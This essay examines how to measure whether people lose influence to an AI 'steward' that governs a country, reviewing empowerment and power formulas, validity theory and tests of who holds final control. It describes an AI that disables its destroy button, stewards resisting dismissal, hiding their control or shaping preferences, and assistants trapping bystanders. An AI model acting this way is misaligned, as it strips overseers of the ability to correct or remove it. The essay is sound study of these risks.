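Empowerment can detect some losses that a steward might cause. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first released as *When Empowerment Disempowers*), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an AI assistant that helps a user but not a bystander in the same room. The simulated rooms are five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears somewhere else once they reach it. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help them reach it.

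The experiment used 400 generated layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and compared the bystander's empowerment three steps ahead with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with random actions.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
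|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants had a reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and ended up standing on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise.

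Another experiment used assistants that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts, an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. Maximising the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

These worlds are tiny and artificial, and an assistant that acts at random is an odd baseline. Still, the bystander's empowerment falls because their actions have less effect on the outcome. The bystander loses no money or health, and a measure of the user's welfare would miss the drop in empowerment. A council would lose empowerment in the same way if its votes stopped deciding where bridges went.

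The choice of baseline matters even more for a steward. The natural baseline is the same country without the steward, but this comparison becomes less informative over time. Once nobody remembers how to run a hospital or a power grid, people would have very few options if the steward disappeared, so by this comparison the steward would seem to have empowered them enormously.

Yang and colleagues also leave out the maximum in Klyubin's formula and define empowerment by how people actually behave. This makes empowerment easier to calculate, but could produce a badly wrong score for a revocable steward. If people have voted to keep the steward at every opportunity for a century, their votes never vary and so carry no information. Their right to dismiss it would then add nothing to a score based on their behaviour.

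### Options that serve nobody's goals

Klyubin's formula does not take into account what anyone might want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far this can mislead. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot blocks all four goals and gives the person a board of seven switches that affect nothing they could care about. At each step they can flip one switch or leave the board alone, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. Another robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore give them the switches and block their goals.

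A steward could let a whole country vote every day, but only on the colours of the bus stops. A measure of power that ignores people's goals can't distinguish this from self-government.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI systems would tend to seek power, but the definition applies to any agent. A goal is a function $R$ that gives every state of the world a number, its reward. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the most reward someone could collect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. Then

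$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

The formula averages over many different goals ($\mathbb{E}_R$). It subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because no action can now change that reward. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an amount per step.

Suppose each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Someone permanently stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number. Someone who can choose between two permanent states has 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With $k$ states to choose from, POWER is $k/(k+1)$. Ana's POWER therefore rises from 8/9 (0.89) to 16/17 (0.94) under the steward. If we consider only goals that concern Mars, it falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In both cases, POWER changes in the same direction as empowerment.

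POWER scores depend heavily on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end gets the highest possible score if the only goal considered is to be there. A researcher might reasonably average over the goals people actually have. If a preference-shaping steward had persuaded everyone to want exactly what it provided, people with a single option would then have a POWER of 1, and the score would measure only whether they got what they wanted. Averaging over goals that people *might* have avoids this, though someone has to decide which goals to include.

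### A measure designed for AI systems to maximise

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose building AI systems whose aim is to increase human power. A steward built this way would at least be trying to preserve people's influence, so it is worth seeing what its formula rewards. For a person $h$ in state $s$, power in bits is

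$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

The sum runs over all the goals $g$ the person might have, and $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that they would reach $g$ if they pursued it, allowing for habits, mistakes and other people's likely actions. If someone can reach any of $k$ goals for certain, the formula gives $\log_2 k$, the same as empowerment. The exponent $\zeta$, usually 2, gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits.

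Allowing for mistakes guards against the bus-stop trick, at least partly. People choose badly from long menus, so past a certain length each new option lowers the score. But the list of goals can still distort the result. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in a successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), that some goals may appear on the list in many more variations than others. If the list has 200 kinds of career and one entry for Mars, taking away Mars barely lowers a steward's score.

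A steward can also raise the score by replacing chance with its own decisions. Suppose four kinds of harvest are equally likely whatever anyone does. The score is $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{16}) = -2$ bits. If a steward takes over the weather and always delivers the same harvest, one goal is certain and the others are impossible, so the score rises to 0, although no human has gained any influence. Heitzig and Potham interpret a fixed outcome as a case in which neither the person nor nature has power. That seems reasonable for a sunrise, but here the steward has power, and the formula has no term for it.

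To combine people's scores, the 2025 paper uses

$$U(s) = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)}\Big)^{\eta}.$$

With $\xi = 1$, a person with no bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with one bit adds 1/2, and a person with ten bits adds about 0.001. A larger sum is worse, so the robot gains most by helping whoever has least. If two people have one bit each, the sum is 1, and taking away one person's only bit raises it above 1 however much the other gains. The exponent $\eta > 1$ discourages the robot from sacrificing people's power at one time for power at another. The robot's long-term aim is the discounted total of $U$ over all future steps.

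Gains to other people can still outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. If three people have one bit each, the sum is 1.5. Reducing one of them to zero bits while raising the other two to three lowers the sum to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. The 2026 paper proves that a gain to $k$ others can never make up for such a loss if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. To protect each person against everyone else in a country of ten million, $\xi$ would have to be about 23. Even that would not help against a steward that treats everyone equally, because the formula counts it as an improvement when the whole public goes from 3 bits to 4, as Ana did.

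The approach has had only a small test so far. Heitzig and Potham simulated a robot and one human, with a locked door between them and the human's goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. That is encouraging, since nobody had told it to open doors. But a simulation with one human can't test how the approach handles inequality or collective decisions. The 2026 paper mentions in a footnote that one could also define the power of *groups* to reach collective goals, which a test for stewardship would need.

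### Estimating power from records

All these formulas need to know what would happen if people pursued goals they may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer something that researchers could estimate from records. They compare the rate $P$ at which people achieve the goal they are pursuing with the rate $Q$ at which the outcome would satisfy a goal picked at random. From these they calculate

$$P\log_2\frac{P}{Q} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-Q},$$

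which is the least that the outcomes must reveal about what people were trying to do.

Suppose many towns each have four possible sites for a bridge and are equally likely to want any of them. If 90% of towns get the site they want, the formula gives 1.37 bits. If a steward chooses the sites without regard to what the towns want, 25% still get theirs by chance, and the formula gives 0. The formula improves on measures of success because it subtracts what people would have got anyway.

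The calculation assumes that every goal is equally likely. If all the towns want the northern site and a steward that pays no attention to them always builds in the north, $P$ is 1 and $Q$ is still 1/4. The formula gives 2 bits, the maximum, when the right answer is 0. The estimate therefore fails when a steward agrees with people or has persuaded them to agree with it. The formula could still be useful for questions on which people's wishes vary widely.

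### Scores for the five stewards

We can compare the stewards by supposing that Ana again has the casting vote and that every steward has created 16 jobs. The preference-following steward lets her choose any of them and follows her vote on Mars. It would also leave if she asked, which would return her to the 8 states she could bring about before, now without a steward. She can therefore bring about 16 × 2 + 8 = 40 states, as she can under the revocable steward. The preference-shaping steward lets her choose freely but would not leave. The limit-setting steward forbids settling Mars. The welfare-directed steward forbids it too, and also closes four jobs that it thinks are bad for her.

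| | States Ana can bring about | Empowerment, in bits | POWER | Mars alone, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steward | 8 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Preference-following | 40 | 5.3 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Welfare-directed | 12 | 3.6 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Preference-shaping | 32 | 5.0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Limit-setting | 16 | 4.0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Revocable | 40 | 5.3 | 0.98 | 1 |

Heitzig and Potham's $W$ equals empowerment here if each state counts as one goal and Ana makes no mistakes. By every overall score, all five stewards leave her more powerful than she was without one, including the one that overrules her for her own good. Counting Mars alone correctly picks out the welfare-directed and limit-setting stewards. It misses the preference-shaping steward because all these measures track what Ana could achieve if she wanted to, and she could still send settlers to Mars, even though she will never want to. To detect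 that steward's influence, a researcher would have to vary what the *steward* wants, as with the persuaded voters earlier.

The right to dismiss the steward adds only 0.3 bits to Ana's score. Under the revocable steward, she could bring about 40 states with that right and 32 without it, and $\log_2(40/32) \approx 0.3$. The right adds so little because the measure counts all options equally, but most people would not see the right to remove a ruler as just one more option, because it protects all the others.

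An AI that sincerely maximised this measure of human power might well make itself impossible to dismiss. In their own analysis, Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that can disable its pause and destroy buttons. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. In one case, people can reach about 100 goals with the robot's help, and it expects a 0.1% chance at each step that they will destroy it. It leaves the destroy button working only if people could still reach about 92 goals without it. If the expected chance is 1%, it always disables the button.

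### Power held by permission

The table gives the preference-following and revocable stewards the same scores, although only the revocable one has to obey, because the formulas take the steward's behaviour as given. Turner and colleagues model one agent in a fixed environment, so their formula would treat a steward as part of that environment, like gravity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build the robot's policy into the channel between a person's actions and the results. Heitzig and Potham use the policy the robot actually follows. If the robot will do what Ana asks, her power to get things done through it counts in full.

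One alternative is to score people under the worst behaviour open to the steward. Let $P(\pi)$ be Ana's score when the steward follows policy $\pi$, and let $\Pi$ be the set of all the policies it could follow. The worst-case score is

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} P(\pi).$$

Under worst-case scoring, a preference-following steward would leave Ana with 0 bits, because it could refuse every request and assign her a job, leaving her one possible state. The same goes for the welfare-directed, preference-shaping and limit-setting stewards. Only with the revocable steward would she keep 3 bits, because she could dismiss it if it disobeyed and return to the 8 states she had before. Worst-case scoring comes close to expressing non-domination as a formula.

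The score then depends on which policies $\Pi$ includes. The law requires the revocable steward to leave when people dismiss it. But if it runs the police and the power grid, it may be physically able to stay, and adding that policy to $\Pi$ reduces Ana's score to 0. It is then hard to justify leaving out what other people could physically do. In a country with no steward, the army could seize power, or Ana's neighbours could band together and lock her up. If the worst case includes all such possibilities, everyone scores 0 in every country, so the measure can't show that anyone has lost power. This result is the mathematical form of the objection that nobody could ever be free in the republican sense.

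To get a useful answer, we have to leave out of $\Pi$ whatever the steward could not get away with. That means judging whether officials would refuse its orders, whether people would protest, and whether people could manage without it. These judgements are not part of any of the formulas, and if two researchers disagreed about them, one could give a country 0 bits and the other could give the same country 3 bits.

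Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper contains a limited form of worst-case reasoning. Its simulated human plans cautiously, expecting the robot to take the worst action that it has not ruled out by a binding promise. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and a person can press one of two buttons. If the robot has promised to do A for one button and B for the other, a rational person gets whichever task they want, and the score is 1 bit. If the robot secretly intends to respond in the same way but has promised nothing, the person expects the worst from both buttons and presses one at random. They get what they want half the time, and the score is $\log_2(2 \times \tfrac14) = -1$ bit.

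In Ana's vote on Mars, a revocable steward that really is bound by the result gives her 1 bit. A steward with final power can't make a binding promise, because nobody could hold it to one, so a cautious Ana would vote at random and score −1, even if it always obeyed. The formula therefore distinguishes the two stewards, but strangely, it does so because Ana has given up voting for what she wants. The formula also allows her to vote for it out of habit, in which case the steward obeys and the difference disappears. The 2026 version lets the researcher choose the model of human behaviour, which can include how people learn from the robot's past actions. After sixty years of obedience, Ana would presumably trust the steward and score 1 bit again.

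A middle approach is to include some probability that the steward will change. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot's model include a small chance at each step that it becomes corrupted and works against human power, partly so that it doesn't let people depend on it too much. The steward in the earlier example had a 55% chance of still having good aims after sixty years. If it would forbid settling Mars once its aims went wrong, Ana can be sure of staying on Earth if she wants to, but has only a 55% chance of getting settlers to Mars. Her score for that decision is then $\log_2(1 + 0.55^2)$, or about 0.4 bits instead of 1.

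This approach avoids giving full credit, as scoring actual behaviour does, or giving every steward zero, as scoring the worst case does. But it requires an estimate of how reliable the steward is, and it would still give the full bit to a steward that was certain never to change.

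## Is a measure that misses the loss invalid?

The Human Development Index is near 1 under all five stewards, so it can't identify the one that people can dismiss. This is a problem if someone cites the index as evidence that people still have their influence, but it is hardly a fault in an index of development. Whether the index is invalid when used as evidence of influence depends on whether validity is a property of the index or of the conclusion drawn from it.

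### Two accounts of validity

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid for temperature because a rise in temperature makes mercury expand, regardless of how the reading is used.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of a score's meaning and of the actions people base on it. Messick wrote mainly about exams but also applied the account to social indicators, such as the school dropout rate. Messick describes two main threats to validity. A score can leave out an important part of the concept it is meant to measure (*construct underrepresentation*), or it can respond to something else (*construct-irrelevant variance*), as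 when pupils who know the facts fail a science exam because they read badly.

Messick also considers the social consequences of using a score, but harm counts against validity only when it comes from a flaw in the measure, such as something it leaves out. Suppose an accurate measure showed that people had no influence, so they threw out a good steward and tuberculosis came back. For Messick that would be a problem of social policy, because the measure was right. If people instead trusted the Human Development Index, stopped watching their steward and lost the power to dismiss it, the harm would count against the validity of using the index in that way, because the index doesn't measure human influence.

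The two accounts are partly about different things. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes one as about measuring instruments and the other as about inferences. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* adds that many researchers think the accepted definition is the factual one, whether a test measures what it is supposed to, although the current consensus definition concerns whether an interpretation is justifiable.

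Borsboom and colleagues' account seems to fit better here, because whether a score responds to human influence is a factual question. But Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, shows that their causal condition can be too weak or too strong. Suppose intelligence slightly raises people's incomes, and people with more money take more holidays. If any causal effect is enough, a good survey of holidays is a valid intelligence test. By the same reasoning, life expectancy is a valid measure of human influence if voters sometimes get their governments to build clinics. If all variation in the attribute, and nothing else, must affect the score, even the best intelligence test is invalid, because mood and motivation also affect scores.

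Larroulet Philippi concludes that we can judge an instrument only for a particular purpose, and that it is valid if it lets us correctly draw the conclusions we needed it for. This view keeps the causal question and adds Messick's concern with use. The purpose of a disempowerment measure is to find out whether people are losing influence as AI takes over more of running society.

### The argument from matched pairs

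The case against a measure that misses the loss then goes as follows.

1. A measure is valid for showing whether people have lost influence only if its score differs between societies that are alike in welfare but clearly differ in influence.
2. It is valid for this purpose only if its score is also about the same in societies that are alike in influence but differ in welfare.
3. A country with a revocable steward and a country with a welfare-directed steward can be alike in welfare and clearly differ in influence.
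4. A prosperous democracy and a poor district that governs itself can be alike in influence and differ in welfare.
5. Therefore, a measure that gives the same score to the two countries in premise 3, or very different scores to the two societies in premise 4, is not valid for showing whether people have lost influence.

Below, "the equal-welfare pair" means the countries in premise 3, and "the equal-influence pair" means the societies in premise 4. Premise 1 is stronger than Borsboom and colleagues' condition because it requires the score to respond to influence in *these* countries, not just somewhere. Premise 2 comes from Messick's worry about construct-irrelevant variance. It doesn't follow from Borsboom and colleagues' account, since they allow a score to have causes other than the attribute it measures.

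Premise 2 says "about the same" because no social measure is pure. How much impurity is too much depends on how far welfare moves. In the earlier notation, a reading changes by $a\,\Delta W + b\,\Delta I$. The equal-welfare pair isolates $b$, and the equal-influence pair isolates $a$. If a steward raises welfare by $\Delta W$, the reading falls only when people lose more influence than

$$\frac{a}{b}\,\Delta W.$$

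In the earlier example, where $a$ and $b$ were both 1 and welfare rose by 3, that threshold was 3 units of influence. If $a$ were 0.1, the threshold would be 0.3. A measure that works well when welfare barely changes could therefore fail when a steward greatly improves welfare.

Researchers who study tests of AI systems use a similar statistical argument. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for *convergent validity* (tests of the same thing agree) and *discriminant validity* (tests of different things don't agree too closely). One could check indicators of welfare and influence in the same way across today's countries. But where welfare and influence rise and fall together, this check has the same weakness as a test on a collapse.

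### Life expectancy and the power to reverse decisions

Life expectancy can fail on both pairs and still be a good measure of health. If both countries in the equal-welfare pair have excellent hospitals and a life expectancy of 86, it fails because it gives them the same score despite their difference in influence. If people live to 83 in the prosperous democracy and 61 in the farming district, it also fails on the equal-influence pair, because the scores differ although influence is the same.

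The share of public decisions that people can reverse against their ruler's will tracks influence much better. It is 100% under the revocable steward and zero under the welfare-directed one. It is also 100% in both the democracy and the farming district if voters there can overturn any government decision. This is unsurprising, because the indicator nearly repeats the definition of influence. The main difficulty is finding out which decisions people *could* reverse.

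A researcher might settle for something visible, such as whether voters have ever removed a government. Knutsen and Wig (2015), in *Government Turnover and the Effects of Regime Type*, find a problem with a well-known measure of democracy that requires this, which is that voters are less likely to remove a government when the economy is doing well. Suppose two young democracies have the same rules and equally honest elections, but voters in one keep their government during a boom while voters in the other remove theirs during a recession. Only the second country counts as a democracy, so the measure fails the equal-influence pair. It would also fail the equal-welfare pair if a revocable steward governed so well that people kept it for two hundred years, because its record would match that of a steward they could never dismiss.

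A measure can fail in this way even if its designer meant it to measure disempowerment. In an example from *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a person repeatedly makes the same worthwhile choice but has come to rely on a benevolent AI adviser, which always recommends what they would have done anyway. One of the paper's measures subtracts what the person now gets from what they could have got alone, which gives a loss of zero. Another measure is the value they could be sure of getting however the adviser behaved. If they automatically follow the advice 60% of the time, this guaranteed value falls to 40% of what it was. The paper acknowledges that the first measure misses a loss of control that the second detects.

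### Is a steward outside the measure's range?

Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so a mercury thermometer is useless in an Antarctic winter, but it can still measure a child's fever. One could defend V-Dem's electoral democracy index in the same way, since its designers had human rulers in mind. On this view, the index's high score for a country with an AI steward doesn't make it invalid for countries with human rulers.

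That defence works for anyone comparing Norway with Saudi Arabia, or Kuwait in 2015 with Kuwait in 2025. As Larroulet Philippi points out, researchers routinely limit validity to particular conditions and don't assume that an anxiety scale that works in France will work in Chile. But the defence fails for anyone who wants to track people's influence while AI takes over the government, because they would be using the measure outside the conditions in which it works.

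Nobody knows how much of a government AI can run before an index of elections stops responding to people's influence. If an AI steward hid its control, the index would keep producing plausible scores, so its users would need separate evidence that elected officials still controlled policy before they could trust it.

### Is a proxy good enough?

Researchers often can't observe what they care about, so they use a proxy, something convenient that correlates with it. If people with more influence usually live better, a measure of welfare might be a good enough proxy for influence.

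A proxy can correlate highly with what it stands for and still be wrong in the countries that matter. Suppose that, of 200 countries, 95 have high welfare and high influence, 95 have low welfare and low influence, and the other ten have stewards, high welfare and low influence. The correlation between welfare and influence is 0.90, but someone who inferred influence from welfare would be wrong about all ten countries with stewards.

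But a steward raises welfare directly. Larroulet Philippi describes a medical example from the philosopher Stegenga. The Hamilton scale for depression has seventeen questions, some about sleep, because depressed people often sleep badly. Researchers might reasonably use it to find out which of two regions has more depression. But in a drug trial, a sleeping pill could improve patients' scores without relieving their depression. Similarly, a steward that cures cancer would improve a welfare proxy without increasing human influence.

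A proxy for human influence can be good enough for a rough comparison, provided nobody is raising it without also raising people's influence. It isn't good enough to show whether people are losing influence to an AI, particularly when the company that built the AI uses it to reassure them that they aren't. Researchers can only know that the correlation still holds if they sometimes measure influence in another way, though a proxy can save them work between those checks.

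### Can any case refute a measure of a disputed concept?

Lukes and Haglund think that every definition of power depends on moral and political views. If that is right, someone whose measure failed the matched pairs could reply that they meant something else by "influence".

Ingham and Wiens (2020), in *Defining 'democracy'*, discuss a similar reply about democracy. They imagine a scholar who defines a democracy as any regime *without* competitive elections. This definition is as precise and easy to apply as the usual one, since it only swaps the labels. We would still reject it, because the scholar has changed the subject. Ingham and Wiens suggest that people keep to the same subject by agreeing about *anchor cases*, clear examples that fix what they are talking about. For someone who regards ancient Athens as a model democracy, a definition that excludes Athens must be about something else,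 but disagreement over a borderline case is much weaker evidence that the subject has changed.

The preference-following steward is a borderline case. On Sen's account of effective power, its subjects would have a good deal of influence, while Dowding would call them lucky. A measure's score for this steward can't show that the measure is invalid unless its designer has said which view is right.

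In the country with the bridge, by contrast, neither the council's vote nor its wishes affected the site, so neither Sen nor Barry would say the council had any power over the bridge. A company that defined influence as satisfaction and then announced that its steward had given people more influence would be changing the subject, as the scholar did.

The dispute gives designers a reason to be specific about what they are measuring. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper about tests of AI, recommends a procedure from Wallach and colleagues. Researchers start with the *background concept*, the loose set of meanings people attach to a word, then choose a precise version, the *systematised concept*, and only then design an instrument to measure that version. For human influence, the systematised concept might be what would change if people voted differently today, or what people could get even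 if the steward opposed it. The preference-following steward could score high on the first and zero on the second, and both scores could be valid.

### Are imagined cases evidence?

The argument only needs the paired societies to be possible and it to be clear what score each would get, so it doesn't matter that nobody has ever lived under a steward. For the Human Development Index, we can calculate the scores from the formula, which takes no account of who is in charge. Similarly, programmers test software on made-up inputs, and a wrong answer is a fault in the program even if no customer has entered those inputs. Imagined cases are no evidence that a steward will ever exist, or that people would be content under one.

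Ingham and Wiens argue that simplified hypothetical cases are better than real ones for testing a definition. One advantage is that everybody can agree on the facts. If two people classify a real country differently, they may disagree about what democracy is, or merely about whether the last election was honest.

The objection is much stronger against predictions of how people would behave. No formula gives the life satisfaction of people whose steward has just refused them cigarettes. It is reasonable to predict that a steward that shapes people's preferences would get the highest approval, but it would be rash to call a survey invalid because of that prediction. It is safer to say that a survey would miss a hidden steward.

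Passing an imagined case is also weaker evidence than failing one. The share of decisions that people can reverse passed both pairs because the example stipulated what people could reverse. A researcher studying a real country would have to find that out, and might get it badly wrong. The matched pairs can therefore rule out a measure for a given use, but they can't show that it works in practice.

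### Why a record of agreement proves nothing

*Classifying Political Regimes* (Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues, 1996) sorted 141 countries into democracies and dictatorships for the years up to 1990. Botswana was hard to classify. It had elections, several parties, little repression and no exceptional allegations of fraud, but the same party had won every election since independence, so nobody knew whether it would leave office if it lost.

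Ruling parties in other countries responded differently to election setbacks. Japan's stayed in office for decades, then lost and let the opposition take over. Malaysia's won an absolute majority of votes in two elections but not in the third, in 1969. It then declared a state of emergency, closed parliament and rewrote the rules to prevent another such result. The parties' earlier victories gave no clear sign of how each would respond.

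Alvarez and colleagues decided that they would rather mistake a democracy for a dictatorship than the reverse. If a party had held office for more than two terms and never lost an election, they counted the country as a dictatorship. This rule determined the classification of 389 of their 4,730 country-years. If the party later lost and left office, they counted all its years in power under the same rules as democratic, which they admitted took "a leap of inference". Botswana's ruling party lost in 2024 and gave up power. By that reasoning, the country had been democratic for almost six decades before there was evidence of it.

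A steward that agrees with the public presents the same problem, and a little probability theory shows why more years of good government don't help. Suppose we want to know whether people or the steward have the final say. Bayes' rule tells us how to revise the odds that it is the people:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{record if people have the final say})}{P(\text{record if the steward does})}.$$

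When people and the steward both want the bridge at the northern site, it is built there whoever is in control. That outcome has probability 1 in either case, so observing it doesn't change the odds on who is in control, and neither does observing a thousand bridges like it.

Now suppose that people and the steward disagree, and people get their way. This was certain to happen if people have the final say, but if the steward has it, it happened only because the steward chose to yield. Let $q$ be the probability that such a steward yields. The outcome then multiplies the odds that people have the final say by $1/q$. A steward with final power might yield 90% of the time over the colour of a bus stop, so each win for the people there would multiply the odds by only about 1.1. It might yield just 1% of the time over its own dismissal, so a single win there would multiply them by 100. Matching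 that would take 44 wins over bus stops, even if the steward decided each case separately. If it has a policy of always yielding when little is at stake, $q$ is 1, and wins over bus stops don't change the odds, however many there are.

### What could show who is in control?

Disagreements between people and the steward are the obvious place to look for a loss of human influence. Researchers would have to record what people wanted before the steward gave its opinion, since that opinion might change their minds. They could then note who prevailed in each disagreement and give the most weight to those with the highest stakes.

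Serious disagreements may be rare, though, and a steward that wanted to avoid them could keep awkward proposals off the agenda or shape people's wants in advance. A disagreement over dismissing the steward would reveal the most, and human history is not encouraging on this point. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) reports that, as of 2008, 68 countries had never had a peaceful transfer of power between parties after an election. It explains that rulers accept defeat when they believe their opponents would do the same in their place. A steward facing dismissal might have no prospect of returning at the next election. Even if it had no love of power, it could think the stakes were enormous if it expected thousands of children to die without its hospitals. Years of giving way on smaller matters would therefore be poor evidence that it would accept dismissal.

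Researchers could also look for the steward's decisions that people had reversed. Getting a decision reversed is a harder test than winning an argument about a new one, because the steward has to undo something it has already done. Researchers would also need to check whether the reversal lasts. If a town votes to reopen a village school and the steward complies, but two years later every teacher there has had an attractive offer from elsewhere, the vote may have changed very little. A steward could also make a few bad decisions on purpose to give people something to reverse. As with elections, a low number of reversals might mean only that people are satisfied.

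People could rehearse a handover instead of waiting for a quarrel. They could take back a power for a limited time, as in the earlier example of a district that runs its own water supply for a month each year. They would learn more if they chose the date by lot, so that the steward could not prepare, and if they included powers that mattered, such as command of the police or the right to change the steward's software. But a steward may give up command of the police for a week because the handover is temporary. Alvarez and colleagues suspected that many rulers hold elections only when they expect to win, which would make the elections we observe a misleading sample. Rehearsals would be a misleading sample too if the steward could veto them. People would also have good reasons to keep rehearsals small, since a mistake in a hospital could kill someone.

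Regular breaks might do some good apart from what they reveal. In an example from *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, an adviser seeks approval and gets more of it from users who rely on it. If a user's reliance returns to zero after every 15 exchanges, the adviser's best strategy never includes cultivating reliance, but with 16 exchanges between resets, it does. The exact number depends on the assumptions, and a benevolent steward would not be seeking approval. The paper also warns that breaks do not restore abilities people have lost through disuse.

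Those abilities are worth testing directly. Examiners could check every few years whether engineers can restart the power grid without the steward, or whether doctors can diagnose appendicitis unaided. The tests would work even if nobody disagreed with the steward, and they could show a decline long before anyone tried to dismiss the steward. But competence isn't enough for influence, and it isn't always necessary. A country could have superb engineers who can't get into the control room because the steward holds the keys. People who know nothing about power grids can still direct those who do, as voters direct ministers, provided there is someone else they could hire.
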